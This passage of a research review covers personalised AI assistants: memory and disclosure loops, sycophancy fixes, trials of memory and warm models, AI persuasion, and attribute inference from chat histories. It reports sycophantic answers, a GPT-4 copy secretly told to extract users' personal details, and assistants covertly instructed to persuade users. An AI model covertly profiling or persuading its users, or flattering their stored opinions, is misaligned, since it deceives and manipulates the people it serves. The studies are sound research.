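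### How stored disclosures can lead to more

Memory can also affect what users say next. *Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin, 2026) tested this with 300 simulated users, each of whom had 80 sessions with an assistant. Claude Sonnet 5 played the users, wrote their requests and rated the assistant's answers, while four other models took turns as the assistant. The users' 24 attributes, including income, citizenship and disability, came from real respondents to an American census survey.

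After each session, the assistant's model wrote a summary, which the software stored. The assistant read the earlier summaries before replying in one version of the experiment but not in the other. In both versions, the model tried every five sessions to infer the user's attributes from all the summaries so far, so any difference in what it could infer came from the conversations themselves.

The feedback loop has four steps:

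1. A user mentions changing shifts while asking for help with something else, and the summary records it.
2. In a later session, the assistant's answer takes the shift work for granted.
3. The user confirms it and adds a new detail.
4. The next summary records the new detail, which the assistant can bring up again.

With memory, the answers were more helpful and more consistent with earlier sessions. By the later sessions, all four models could also infer more about the users with memory than without, and the gap generally kept growing. This may be because users disclosed more in response to an assistant with memory. They stated or confirmed an attribute in about 21% of their opening messages, with or without memory, but after the assistant had replied, they did so in 18.5% of messages with memory and 12.1% without.

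Kaneko and colleagues then removed the assistant's mentions of some attributes. Over ten sessions, users newly disclosed 37 of every 1,000 of these attributes, compared with 58 of every 1,000 that the researchers left alone. This reduction was more than twice as large as expected from the effect of a single message, which suggests that each disclosure makes later ones more likely.

Users could not easily stop the model from guessing facts about them. Correcting a wrong guess reveals the right answer, and leaving it uncorrected lets the error become entrenched. Refusing to discuss a subject can also give information away. Simulated users without health insurance declined to discuss their coverage more often than insured ones did, and a refusal shifted the model's next guess towards "not covered".

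The loop depends on users confirming what the assistant assumes, and in PRISM-X simulated users agreed with models far more than people did. The only direct evidence from people is a pilot in which eight participants used an assistant with memory on for some sessions and off for others. For all eight, the model first inferred more attributes with memory on, even though the researchers had asked participants not to state any. The pilot makes it more plausible that the loop occurs outside simulations, but larger trials are needed to measure how much it changes what real users disclose.

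### When missing context makes an answer unsafe

Leaving out personal context can also be dangerous. Advice to cut back on food to save money may be reasonable for most people but harmful to someone recovering from an eating disorder.

In *Personalized Safety in LLMs*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2025) found that user context improved safety scores by 43.2%, a result cited in the survey *Personalization Meets Safety* (Luo, Han and colleagues, 2026). Wu and Sun's team assembled 14,000 scenarios in seven areas, including health, money and relationships. Half came from Reddit posts and half were synthetic. Each scenario pairs a question with facts about the user, such as age, emotional state and any history of self-harm. In one, an anxious 23-year-old asks whether to leave a partner of five years.

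Six models answered each question with and without these facts. GPT-4o, which saw the facts in both cases, rated the answers from 1 to 5 for sensitivity to risk, empathy and fit with the user's situation. The average rose from 2.8 without the facts to 4.0 with them. The 43.2% is the relative increase in this rating, not a 43.2% drop in the number of harmful answers.

Some of the improvement is close to automatic, because one of the three ratings directly measures tailoring, and a model can hardly tailor an answer to facts it has not received. But the gain is not just a product of the scoring, since sensitivity to risk also improved in all six models, and GPT-4o's ratings closely matched those of human annotators on 350 cases.

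The choice of questions explains much of the apparent conflict with PRISK. Wu and colleagues chose questions that carry different risks for different people, while PRISK's test for irrelevant references uses questions where the user's identity should make no difference. The two studies share a lead author, Yuchen Wu, and build their profiles in a similar way. Context can therefore improve answers to some questions and make answers to others worse. Its overall value depends on how often people ask each kind of question, which neither study measures.

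A model can have the facts about a user and still use them poorly, as Kempermann and colleagues found for highly vulnerable users. *Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (2025), cited by Luo and colleagues, tested 20 widely used models and found that they had limited ability to adapt their safety behaviour to the user.

A system may get much of the benefit without the whole profile. Wu and colleagues found that a user's emotional state and mental health improved the ratings more than most other facts. Their system, RAISE, plans in advance which facts to ask for in many example situations by searching for the most useful ones. For a new question, it follows the plan for the most similar example and stops once it has enough information to answer safely. It asked for 2.7 facts on average and raised safety scores by up to 31.6%.

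### Which fixes keep the benefit

The most useful tests of a fix measure both the harm it prevents and the benefit it preserves. Bensal and colleagues also tested three changes to Mem0 on a separate set of 1,986 questions about long conversations, to check whether the system still remembered what people said.

| Change | Effect on the problem | Effect on the benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Warn the model that memories may be mistaken opinions (Bensal and colleagues) | Sycophancy on moral questions falls from 41.0% to 26.5% | Recall falls from 73.6% to 72.6% |
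| Extract memories from the assistant's replies as well | Falls to 20.3% | Recall rises to 75.2% |
| Store a summary of the conversation instead of separate memories | Falls to 12.8% | Recall rises to 75.7% |
| Tell the assistant not to state or assume user attributes (Kaneko and colleagues) | The record reveals about as much as without memory | Most of the gain in answer quality remains |
| Reject user messages that state an attribute or hint at one | The record reveals less | Answer quality falls to about the level without memory |

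Summaries performed best, but Bensal and colleagues do not yet recommend replacing memory extraction with them. Their summary method cannot reconcile new information with old, so contradictions would build up over months of use. Software that extracted memories from the assistant's replies often recorded the assistant's correction as something the user believed, so it stored two contradictory opinions for that user.

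Wang and colleagues asked models to consider, before answering, whether the profile and memories were necessary. This largely stopped Claude Haiku 4.5 from making irrelevant references, raising its score from 15.6 to 91.0. It helped much less with the other problems. GPT-5.4-mini's share of useful options rose only from 39.1% to 45.4%, and its resistance to sycophancy from 20.3 to 48.0, while the figures without context were 86.5% and 99.5. A model can avoid mentioning a user's preferences and still let them determine its answer. The improvement in irrelevant references also doesn't show that models still personalised when it was helpful, because a model that ignored every profile would get a perfect score on that test.

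Jain and colleagues suggest that a system could detect sycophancy by comparing its personalised answer with one written without context. If the user asks "Was I wrong?", a different verdict would be a warning sign. But the same check might flag the personalised answer to a medication question because it took the user's allergy into account, so the system would still have to judge whether the context was relevant.

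## Trials of how personalised assistants affect their users

Researchers use randomised trials to measure how personalised assistants affect their users. Comparing a personalised answer with a generic one shows only how personal context changes what the model writes. In a trial, researchers randomly assign each participant a personalised or a generic assistant, so a consistent difference between the groups is an effect of personalisation or of something else that differed between the two assistants.

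### Five days of relationship advice

For *Tailored to you*, published in September 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind had 992 people talk to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. Each day had a set topic, such as boundaries with a draining friend or a difficult conversation the person needed to have. Everyone had first filled in a long questionnaire about their personality, values, politics, work, hobbies and recent life events.

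The control group's chatbot started afresh each day. The memory group's chatbot received a summary of the person's earlier sessions, and the survey group's received a summary of the questionnaire. Participants did not know which version they had, but the memory and survey groups both rated their chatbot as much more personalised than the control group rated theirs.

The researchers preregistered their main questions, publishing them with an analysis plan before collecting the data. On most of these questions, neither personalised group differed significantly from the control group.

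| Outcome | Measure | Effect of memory or survey |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the chatbot | Choice among seven pictures of two circles that overlap more or less | None detected |
| Over-reliance | Number of impossible suggestions accepted from an AI assistant | None detected |
| Self-reported disclosure | Ratings of how deep or intimate the conversations were and how much the person revealed | None detected |
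| Comfort with asking a chatbot for advice | Rating from 1 to 7 | None detected |
| Regret about sharing information | Agreement with three statements | None detected |

Over the five days, closeness, the reported depth of conversations, and ratings of the chatbot's usefulness and competence rose in all three groups. Researchers who followed only people with a personalised assistant could easily have mistaken this effect of familiarity for an effect of personalisation.

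The result on over-reliance is less informative than the one on closeness. After the last session, participants listed uses for a paperclip and could copy from 20 AI suggestions, ten of which the researchers classed as impossible, such as extending a wifi signal. The researchers told participants they would pay only for valid uses. But everyone saw the same suggestions, so the task tested whether trust in a personalised chatbot carries over to generic advice. Some of the "impossible" uses are also debatable. One was replacing a compass needle, which a magnetised paperclip can do.

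After the trial, the control and memory groups were less comfortable than before with asking other people for personal advice, while the survey group's comfort with asking friends and experts held steady. The difference between the survey and control groups on asking experts was the one preregistered difference that was statistically significant. The researchers suggest that a chatbot working from a questionnaire seems more like a machine, so people are less inclined to use it in place of a human adviser, but they did not test this explanation. The trial also cannot show that chatbots caused the drop in the other groups, because every group used one.

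The trial could have missed small effects. The researchers aimed for 380 people per group, enough to reliably detect a difference of 0.3 standard deviations (a measure of how much scores typically vary), but ended up with about 330.

### More disclosures and less trust in the advice

The researchers also ran analyses they had not planned in advance. They did not correct these for the number of comparisons, so some of the differences they found are probably due to chance.

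In one of these analyses, a language model counted each separate feeling, opinion, experience or fact that participants shared about themselves. The count rose by 0.25 per session in the memory group and by 0.16 in the control group. Over the five days, it averaged 3.34 per conversation with memory and 3.04 without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The extra disclosures were mostly opinions and personal experiences. These results from real people weakly support the disclosure loop that Kaneko and colleagues simulated. The memory group did not rate its conversations as more intimate, perhaps because people did not notice that they were saying more, or because what they added was not very private.

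Participants also rated, from 1 to 7, whether they would act on the day's advice. After the first session, ratings were 0.34 points lower in the memory group and 0.39 points lower in the survey group than in the control group. The researchers suggest that people may resent a chatbot that seems to know them before they have built rapport with it.

That explanation does not fit the memory group, whose chatbot had no stored information on the first day. But from the start, both personalised chatbots had a long prompt telling them to tailor their answers and give very few generic ones, while the control chatbot had no such instructions. The researchers acknowledge in a footnote that these instructions may explain the early difference. A chatbot told to be specific about someone it has no information about may give worse advice. The survey group's ratings then rose faster than the control group's,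 closing about half of the gap by the fifth day.

In a figure caption, the researchers say that survey-based personalisation may increase regret about sharing information and that memory makes the chatbot seem less creepy. Their estimates don't support either statement, because both differences are small enough to be due to chance.

### Four weeks with and without memory

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, let the model's memory build up for longer. About 2,000 British adults talked to a version of Llama 3.1 70B for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. For 999 of them, chosen at random, the model received summaries of their earlier conversations, while for the other 997 it started afresh each time.

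Memory was a secondary question in this trial. The main one was how a relationship-seeking model, one that acts like a friend, affects its users. The researchers controlled this behaviour with a steering vector, a list of numbers v that they added to the model's internal activations h at one layer:

h → h + λv

The model was warmest at λ = 1, was cold and formal at λ = −1, and behaved as usual at λ = 0. The table compares the effects of warmth (positive rather than negative λ) with those of memory. Differences are in points on scales from 0 to 100, except in the last row.

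| Outcome | Effect of a relationship-seeking model | Effect of memory |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the model is | +7.4 | None detected |
| How likeable it is | +5.4 | None detected |
| How helpful it is | None detected | None detected |
| Whether it is more like a friend than a tool | +14.5 | +3.0 |
| How conscious AI seems | +11.0 | +4.5 |
| Emotional and social health after four weeks | None detected | None detected |

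Memory had weak effects, but people did notice it. When asked whether the model seemed to remember earlier conversations, people whose model had memory answered 83.6 out of 100 on average, compared with 33.0 for those whose model had none. Kirk and colleagues suggest that a warm manner can create an illusion of personalisation. Even among people whose model had no memory, those with a relationship-seeking model rated it 13.2 points more personalised than those with a distant one.

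Some effects of warmth changed over the month. People rated the relationship-seeking models 11 points more engaging than the distant ones in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging in the twentieth. They also grew sadder about their conversations ending, especially if their model was relationship-seeking, and most of this rise came in the final week. A five-day trial would have measured the early appeal but missed most of these changes. Training on people's immediate ratings made the models in PRISM-X more relationship-seeking, and this trial suggests that some of the appeal rewarded by such training will wear off.

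### Does tailoring make a model more persuasive?

An assistant could also use personal information about its user to change the user's mind. Three groups of researchers tested whether tailoring makes AI arguments more convincing. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) and *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) reported that it does. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) found only a small effect. The experiments differ in the information the model had, what it did and what the researchers measured.

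| Study | What the model knew | Task | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matz and colleagues | Usually one trait, such as extraversion or a moral value | Write an advert or a political appeal | How persuasive people found it and how much they said they would pay |
| Salvi and colleagues | Gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation | Debate a person for about ten minutes | Change in agreement, from 1 to 5 |
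| Hackenburg and colleagues | The person's view of the issue and reasons for it; in some versions, also nine demographic and political facts | Chat with a person, for nine minutes on average | Agreement with a political statement, from 0 to 100 |

Matz and colleagues had GPT-3 and ChatGPT write messages for particular kinds of people, such as an iPhone advert for "someone who is extraverted and enthusiastic". People tended to prefer adverts that matched their own openness or extraversion, but matching on agreeableness made no difference. Telling participants that an AI had tailored the adverts to personality did not remove the effect.

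Most of these studies compared a matched message with one written for somebody else, so they don't show whether matching works better than a good general message. The results also vary with the outcome measured. In one study, people who were one standard deviation more extraverted said they would pay $33 more for the phone in an advert aimed at extraverts. But in a preregistered study in which 320 people each saw only one version of an advert and one of a speech, matching raised ratings of persuasiveness without significantly changing what people said they would pay or donate. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (2024) also relies on ratings, with people finding political adverts more persuasive when the text suited their openness to experience.

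Salvi and colleagues assigned 900 Americans a debate topic, a side to argue and an opponent, which was either GPT-4 or another person, and measured their opinions before and after the debate. Some opponents also received the six facts about the participant. The main result was that the odds of ending up closer to the opponent's view (the probability of doing so divided by the probability of not doing so) were 81.2% higher against GPT-4 with personal facts than against a human without them.

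That comparison changes both the kind of opponent and the use of personal information. Isolating the effect of tailoring requires comparing GPT-4 with the personal facts to GPT-4 without them. The original article reported a significant advantage for tailoring in this second comparison, but the researchers had made a calculation error. *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, September 2026) revised the result. The odds were 48.7% higher with personal facts, but the margin of error runs from 2.9% lower to 127.6% higher, so the difference could be due to chance. The researchers now write that this comparison alone cannot establish a benefit from personalisation.

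*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) repeats the mistaken reading, although it appeared a month after the correction. It cites the 81.2% as the advantage over a persuader without personal data and describes a consensus that personalisation is decisive.

Hackenburg and colleagues had far more data, with almost 77,000 British participants, 19 models and 707 political issues. They tried three ways of personalising a model:

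- adding the person's initial view and reasons to the prompt
- fine-tuning the model on conversations labelled with personal data
- using a second model, trained on personal data, to choose the most persuasive of several candidate replies

Personalisation moved people an extra 0.43 points on average on the 100-point scale (margin of error 0.22 to 0.64). No method added more than 1 point in any experiment.

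Other changes had larger effects. An instruction to give facts and evidence added 2.29 points to the 8.34 models achieved when told only to be as persuasive as possible. Training a second model to choose persuasive replies, without any personal data, added 2.32 points for open models. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart in persuasiveness. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate, so the greater danger in these experiments came from large amounts of partly false evidence that would persuade almost anyone.

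After the correction, the three studies conflict much less than their abstracts suggest. Salvi and colleagues' margin of error includes both no benefit and a large one. Hackenburg and colleagues' estimate is small and precise. Matz and colleagues mainly measured whether people find a matched message persuasive, rather than whether it changes their minds. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) separates these two outcomes and cites experiments in which a chatbot's style changed people's trust and empathy without consistently changing how much they donated to charity.

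The effect in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments may be small partly because users reveal a lot during the conversation. In an exchange of about seven turns, a model with no stored data can still answer the user's objections. The experiments therefore measured what prior information adds to a conversation, rather than the whole benefit of adapting to someone.

Tailoring can also fail in a single message, where the model has no such opportunity. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (2024), GPT-4's political messages were persuasive, but giving the model the reader's personal attributes did not make them more persuasive. This may be because the best arguments for a policy appeal to most people, or because GPT-4 was inaccurate about what particular groups believe. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, agree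 with their critics that this result does not rule out a benefit from better models or other kinds of tailoring.

### Persuasion in ordinary use

All these participants read or discussed whatever the researchers gave them. Outside an experiment, a chatbot can argue for a policy only if the subject comes up. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested how much this matters in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built an assistant similar to ChatGPT and had 3,160 American voters use it for four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, some participants' assistants had secret instructions to argue against the participant's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever a conversation offered a natural opening.

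This covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations. Other participants used an ordinary assistant for the eight weeks and then had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view. That conversation moved attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much. In a hypothetical vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, the two effects would shift the vote by about 1 and 21 percentage points respectively.

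The main obstacle was that the assistants had few openings to bring up basic income. After five weeks, only a third of the people with a covertly persuasive assistant had seen it mention the topic. The researchers then added economic news and suggested questions to everyone's home screen, but 40% of the group still never saw a mention. Even if the whole effect came from the 60% who did, it would be only about 0.06 standard deviations for each of them. Those people mostly saw passing remarks rather than full arguments. When Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with an assistant that had similar secret instructions, their attitudes to it moved by 0.17 standard deviations, and some of the change remained three weeks later.

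The trial does not show how much personalisation contributed to its results. Participants in any group who already used AI could bring over their preferences from their old assistant, and the covert assistant used only one fact about each person to choose which side to argue. It also had to promote the same subject to everyone, whereas a persuader with access to people's chat histories could match the subject to what each person already talks about. Opportunities to persuade are easier to find in commerce, because people often ask chatbots what to buy, which also makes chatbots attractive to advertisers.

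### Long-term use and vulnerable people

Short trials are a good way to test claims about immediate effects. If memory made most people feel much closer to a chatbot within a week, the DeepMind researchers would very probably have seen it. Researchers can also follow up with participants after a trial ends. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted some of their participants a month later and found that 36% to 42% of the change in opinion remained.

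A month is still short compared with years of daily use, and slow changes are hard to extrapolate. In the DeepMind trial, the gap in counted disclosures between the memory and control groups grew by about 0.1 per session. If that continued for a year of daily sessions, the memory group would make 35 more disclosures per conversation than the control group. That is implausible, so the growth must level off, but five days of data are too few to estimate where.

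In both the five-day and the four-week trial, the researchers paid participants and decided how often they talked to the chatbot and roughly for how long. The researchers therefore could not observe whether memory leads people to use an assistant more, or makes them reluctant to switch to a service that would have to learn about them from scratch. If personalisation harms people mainly by increasing their use, a trial that fixes the amount of use will miss that harm.

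Averages can also hide harm to a vulnerable minority. A harm that affects one user in a thousand would probably affect nobody in a group of 330. Kirk and colleagues looked for a more common warning sign and found that 23% of their participants liked the AI less over time while becoming sadder to part from it. They estimate that for every 23 people given a relationship-seeking model instead of a distant one, one additional person showed this pattern. For people who also discussed emotional topics, the figure was one in 11. They did not report such an estimate for memory.

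The people at greatest risk may be missing from such trials, or better protected in them than elsewhere. The DeepMind researchers left out people who skipped many questions or gave nearly identical answers throughout, which improves the data but may exclude some who are unwell or distracted. Kirk and colleagues monitored their participants' welfare and gave them a button to end a conversation and report harm. These precautions are sensible, but someone using a commercial chatbot alone may have neither.

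The persuasion experiments are similarly limited, because an average gain of 0.43 points from personalisation could mean that everyone moved slightly, or that 5% of people moved by 8.6 points and the rest did not move. The researchers also assigned people to conversations at random, so they measured whether personal data helps a model decide what to say, but not whether the same data could help a company or a fraudster decide whom to approach. For example, a lender that could find people whose chats mention missed rent payments might sell them an expensive loan with a generic message.

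## Studies of what chat records reveal

Attribute inference means working out something a person has not stated, such as their age or country, from what they write and how they write it. Suppose someone types this to a chatbot: "My viva corrections are due on Friday and the boiler's packed in again. Can you write a polite email to my landlord?"

The message contains clues about the writer, though no name or description. A viva is the oral exam for a doctorate in Britain and some other countries, "packed in" is British slang for "stopped working", and people with landlords rent their homes. A language model learns such associations from its training text, and would probably predict that the writer is a doctoral student in Britain, aged 25 to 34. The prediction could easily be wrong. The writer might be a 50-year-old who went back to university, or someone asking on behalf of a flatmate.

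Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40% of the chatbot's users are aged 25 to 34, and that they are six times as likely as other users to send a message like this. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the sender is in that age group rises from 40% to 80%. Software that labels everyone who sends such a message "25 to 34" will correctly reveal the age group of four in five senders and mislabel the rest.

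*Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026) defines the procedure formally. An attacker, meaning anyone who wants to learn about the user, places fixed instructions before and after the user's text t and gives the result to a model M:

ŷ = M(prefix + t + suffix)

Here ŷ is a list of guesses, one for each attribute, and the attacker tries to get as many right as possible. M is an ordinary model that needs no further training, so the attacker needs only the text and a good prompt. *InferPriv* (2026), a test of AI assistants, allows up to three guesses from a single outgoing message. Its instructions rule out guesses that merely restate a practical request. For example, needing a lift does not count as a private attribute, but a disability that explains the need would.

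### Early results from forum posts

In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) ran the first systematic test of how well large language models infer personal attributes from text. They gave nine models the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked for up to eight attributes per user, including location, income and relationship status. GPT-4's first guess was right 85.5% of the time. In one example, a commenter complains about waiting at a junction for a "hook turn", and GPT-4 infers that the writer is in Melbourne, where drivers make this manoeuvre.

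The researchers read the Reddit users' comments and recorded every attribute they could make out, without asking the users themselves. The 85.5% therefore measures how often GPT-4 agreed with human readers about attributes that people could already infer. Users had stated some of these attributes outright. GPT-4's main advantage was scale, since it cost about a hundredth as much as human readers and took far less time.

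Staab and colleagues then used a commercial tool to remove places, ages, dates, organisations and similar details. GPT-4's accuracy on location fell from about 86% to 55%. Across the attributes the tool covered, accuracy fell from 85.0% to 43.9% in the cases human readers had found easiest, but only from 77.9% to 64.2% in those they had found moderately hard. Deleting a city's name helps when the writer has stated it, but leaves other clues to location, such as local slang.

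A chatbot can also ask questions to find out personal details a user hasn't given. In simulated conversations, the researchers secretly instructed one copy of GPT-4 to find out where a user lived, their age and their sex. Another copy played the user and had instructions not to reveal these details. The chatbot's first guesses were right 59.2% of the time.

More recent work suggests that a single question can reveal something about the person asking it. *Improving User Privacy in Personalized Generation* (2026) tested whether a model could pick the asker's true attribute from a set of plausible alternatives. Across 200 benchmark questions, the model was right 55% of the time when it saw only the question. This figure depends on the number of alternatives, so it is not comparable with the Reddit results.

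### ChatGPT histories from 1,057 people

Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, used real chats and checked the model's guesses against what people reported about themselves. In February 2026, they paid people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to donate their complete ChatGPT histories. The 1,057 people in the main analysis reported their age and country. The recruitment platform supplied their gender, recorded only as male or female.

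The researchers first used Llama 3.3 70B to identify what people had disclosed openly, and it flagged personal information in 34.5% of 1.24 million messages. A quarter of the flagged messages concerned jobs or education, 19% lifestyle and habits, and 12% mood or personality. Only 1.5% concerned the user's age and 0.3% their gender. People kept disclosing personal information throughout their chat histories, with an average of 52% of the flagged messages in the first half.

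The 34.5% is probably too high. The model that sorted messages into categories had instructions to assume that users were asking about themselves unless they clearly indicated otherwise. Zhang and colleagues found that models often mistakenly assume this even without such instructions.

For the inference test, Llama removed every message it identified as stating the user's own age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity. It then read the first 5% of each person's remaining messages, the first 10%, and so on up to all of them. Each time, it wrote a short explanation and guessed the person's country, gender and age bracket.

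Zaman and Garimella scored the guesses with F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of people given a label who belong to that group, and recall is the share of the group's members who are given that label.

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The model correctly identified 181 of the 360 women, a recall of 0.50. It also labelled 56 men as women, so 181 of the 237 people it labelled as women were women, a precision of 0.76. Together, these give an F1 of 0.61 for women. Weighted F1 averages the groups' F1 scores, weighted by group size. With 0.61 for the 360 women and 0.84 for the 697 men, the weighted F1 for gender is 0.76.

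| Attribute | Always guessing the largest group | Simpler statistical model | Llama, first 5% of history | Llama, full history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| Gender | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Age bracket | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.51 |

For country and gender, the first 5% of the history produced about three-quarters of the improvement over always guessing the largest group. Deleting old chats would therefore do little to hide these attributes if even a small part of the history remained. But 5% of a 1,000-message history is 50 messages, so the result does not show what someone reveals in their first question.

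The result for age is much weaker. Even with the full history, Llama scored only slightly higher than the simpler model, which used word frequencies, writing style and broad topics.

Some of the country score may come from obvious clues. According to the article's introduction, software removed the names of people and places, but the methods section describes this software as a tool for counting disclosures, used only on English messages. The filter for self-descriptions did not target the names of cities or currencies. Language was another strong clue, since many Brazilians wrote in Portuguese. The experiment therefore shows that removing explicit self-descriptions is not enough to prevent inference, but it shows less clearly how much a model could infer from style and topic alone.

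### Who the model got wrong

| Group | People | Correctly identified |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 697 | 89% |
| Women | 360 | 50% |
| India | 456 | 95% |
| Brazil | 205 | 81% |
| Nigeria | 206 | 75% |
| Pakistan | 190 | 53% |
| Aged 18–24 | 389 | 69% |
| Aged 25–34 | 424 | 51% |
| Aged 35–44 | 185 | 35% |
| Aged 45 or over | 59 | 0% |

The model read 165 of the 360 women as men and gave no clear answer for another 14. It misplaced about half of the Pakistani users and a quarter of the Nigerian ones, often as Americans or Britons. These misplaced users numbered 140, but the model assigned only 113 people from any country to the United States or Britain, so the paper's introduction is wrong to describe all of them as mistaken for Americans or Britons. India's precision of 0.88 implies that the model also labelled about 60 people from the other three countries as Indian.

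To find out why, Zaman and Garimella analysed 600 of the model's explanations and found four recurring stereotypes. The model treated technical subjects as a sign of a man, technical skill as a sign of a Westerner, fluent English as a sign of an American, and modern interests as a sign of youth. For instance, it placed people over 45 in younger age brackets because they discussed 3D modelling software.

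A model's explanation is not always the real reason for its answer, but the pattern of errors fits these stereotypes. Some of the errors would also occur without any prejudice. Two-thirds of the participants were men, so when the evidence is weak, a guess of "man" is usually right. The sample also contained no Americans, so the model was wrong whenever it called a fluent English speaker American. Among ChatGPT users worldwide, some of those guesses would have been right.

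More text did not always correct the errors. The model recognised 94% of Brazilians from the first quarter of their histories but only 81% from their full histories. It correctly identified at most one of the 59 oldest users at each of the three points for which the researchers report results by age group.

Profiling can therefore expose one user and misdescribe another, even when both ask for the same thing. If a man in Delhi asks for help with Linux, the model will probably identify his gender and country, although he mentioned neither. If a woman in Lahore asks the same question in fluent English, the model may take her for an American man. An assistant that acted on this guess might quote American prices or tax rules to her. She also cannot rely on such mistakes to protect her privacy, because the model identified half of the women correctly and she cannot tell whether she is one of them.

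Jiang and colleagues found that stereotypes can also affect personalised answers. Zaman and Garimella worry mainly about advertisers, who could use such guesses to decide who sees offers of credit, jobs or housing. Zaman and Garimella measured only the guesses, not what companies do with them.

The participants were younger, more comfortable with technology and more fluent in English than most people in the four countries. A newer model might infer more from the same chat histories, or might refuse the task.

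### Chats compared with search and viewing records

For 212 of the Indian participants, Zaman and Garimella obtained Google searches, YouTube searches and lists of watched videos as well as chats. They repeated the test on each type of record separately and also had the model guess religion, education, income and vote in the 2024 general election. They collected data on caste but did not let the model guess it, because they considered the risk of legitimising automated caste profiling too serious.

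| Attribute (weighted F1) | ChatGPT | Google searches | YouTube searches | YouTube videos watched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age bracket | **0.54** | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.39 |
| Education | **0.78** | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Vote | **0.52** | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.29 |
| Gender | 0.88 | **0.90** | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| Income | 0.56 | **0.62** | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| Religion | 0.71 | 0.75 | **0.83** | 0.72 |

ChatGPT histories were best for inferring age, education and voting, perhaps because people explain their circumstances when they ask for help. YouTube searches were best for inferring religion because many people searched directly for prayers, rituals and scripture. Google searches gave the best clues to income, such as queries about premium services or business software, but these clues were often misleading because students looked up products they could not afford and well-paid people searched for ordinary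 things.

Watched videos were the weakest record for every attribute except religion. Users search for things they want to know, while a list of videos includes whatever the user or someone else in the household happened to watch.

Several of the differences are too small to rank the services. On gender, Google's lead over ChatGPT comes mainly from three more correct identifications among 38 women. Always guessing "man" would score 0.74. The gap on religion is large enough to be more convincing. The model failed to identify any of the 18 people aged 45 or over from any of the four records, which suggests that the problem lies more with the model than with the chats.

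A company with several of these records could combine their strengths, but the researchers did not test this. Their results show that a stand-alone chatbot, despite having limited information about a person's life, can support about as much demographic profiling as a search engine.

### How people react to inferences about themselves

People may or may not mind a correct guess about their age or religion. In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) showed 18 American ChatGPT users what a model could infer from their own chats. The inferences came from the researchers' software, not ChatGPT's memory. One model extracted facts from up to 100 recent conversations per person, and a stronger model drew conclusions from those facts. For example, it might infer a salary of $180,000 to $250,000 from a job as a software engineer at Google.

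On average, each participant's 208 messages yielded 411 inferences. Each participant chose six that stood out, and the software added others it classified as especially sensitive. Participants rated 215 inferences in total on scales from 1 to 5, then discussed them and sketched how they would want a system to handle them.

Most people were more interested than upset. Participants judged 77% of the inferences accurate, and their average comfort rating for the system making these inferences was 4.0. But 14 of the 18 gave at least one inference a comfort rating of 1 or 2.

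Participants were much less comfortable with intrusive inferences that surprised them. Their average comfort rating for these was 1.7, compared with 3.2 for intrusive inferences they had expected. One participant accepted that she might be socially isolated but had not expected the system to infer it from her earlier chats.

People objected to some inferences because they were false. The software attributed details from a pasted job advert to the participant who was applying for the job, and it treated another participant's one-off request as a habit. Zhang and colleagues found the same two kinds of error when models listed user attributes. People also objected to accurate inferences that concerned sensitive subjects, such as gender identity or unpublished research, or that seemed to be more than the system needed. One participant, who used ChatGPT mainly for work, saw no need for it to store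 anything about family or emotions.

Comfort depended even more on who would use an inference and for what purpose. The table gives average comfort ratings for all inferences and for the two categories that differed most.

| User and purpose | All inferences | Relationships | Interests |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI company, to improve later conversations | 3.75 | 3.11 | 4.17 |
| Advertisers, to show relevant adverts | 2.58 | 2.09 | 2.89 |
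| Other companies' tools, to act on the user's behalf | 2.34 | 2.03 | 2.61 |

Participants explained that they had chosen to deal with the AI company and got something in return, which was not true of advertisers. But each question paired a specific recipient with a specific purpose, so the ratings do not show which mattered more. People might be just as uncomfortable if the AI company used the inferences for advertising.

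The averages are rough because there were only 18 participants, most of whom used AI daily. People who dislike such analysis are also less likely to volunteer their chat histories for it.

### Values inferred from a month of chats

In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) tested more personal inferences. Twenty people in their twenties chatted for about a month with Day, a chatbot that acted as a friend, sending an average of 159 messages each. They also completed a standard 57-question questionnaire about their values, such as the importance of wealth, tradition or nature. A model then answered the same questions on their behalf, using only the chats.

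The model's answers matched the participants' exactly in 30% of cases and were within one point on the six-point scale in 64%. This is better than chance but not impressive, since random answers would match 17% of the time and could be within one point up to half the time.

Participants then saw two charts of their values, one from the questionnaire and one from the chats, without knowing which was which. Fifteen of the 20 thought the questionnaire's chart represented them better. Some who preferred the chat-based chart explained that they had misread survey questions or tended to choose middling answers.

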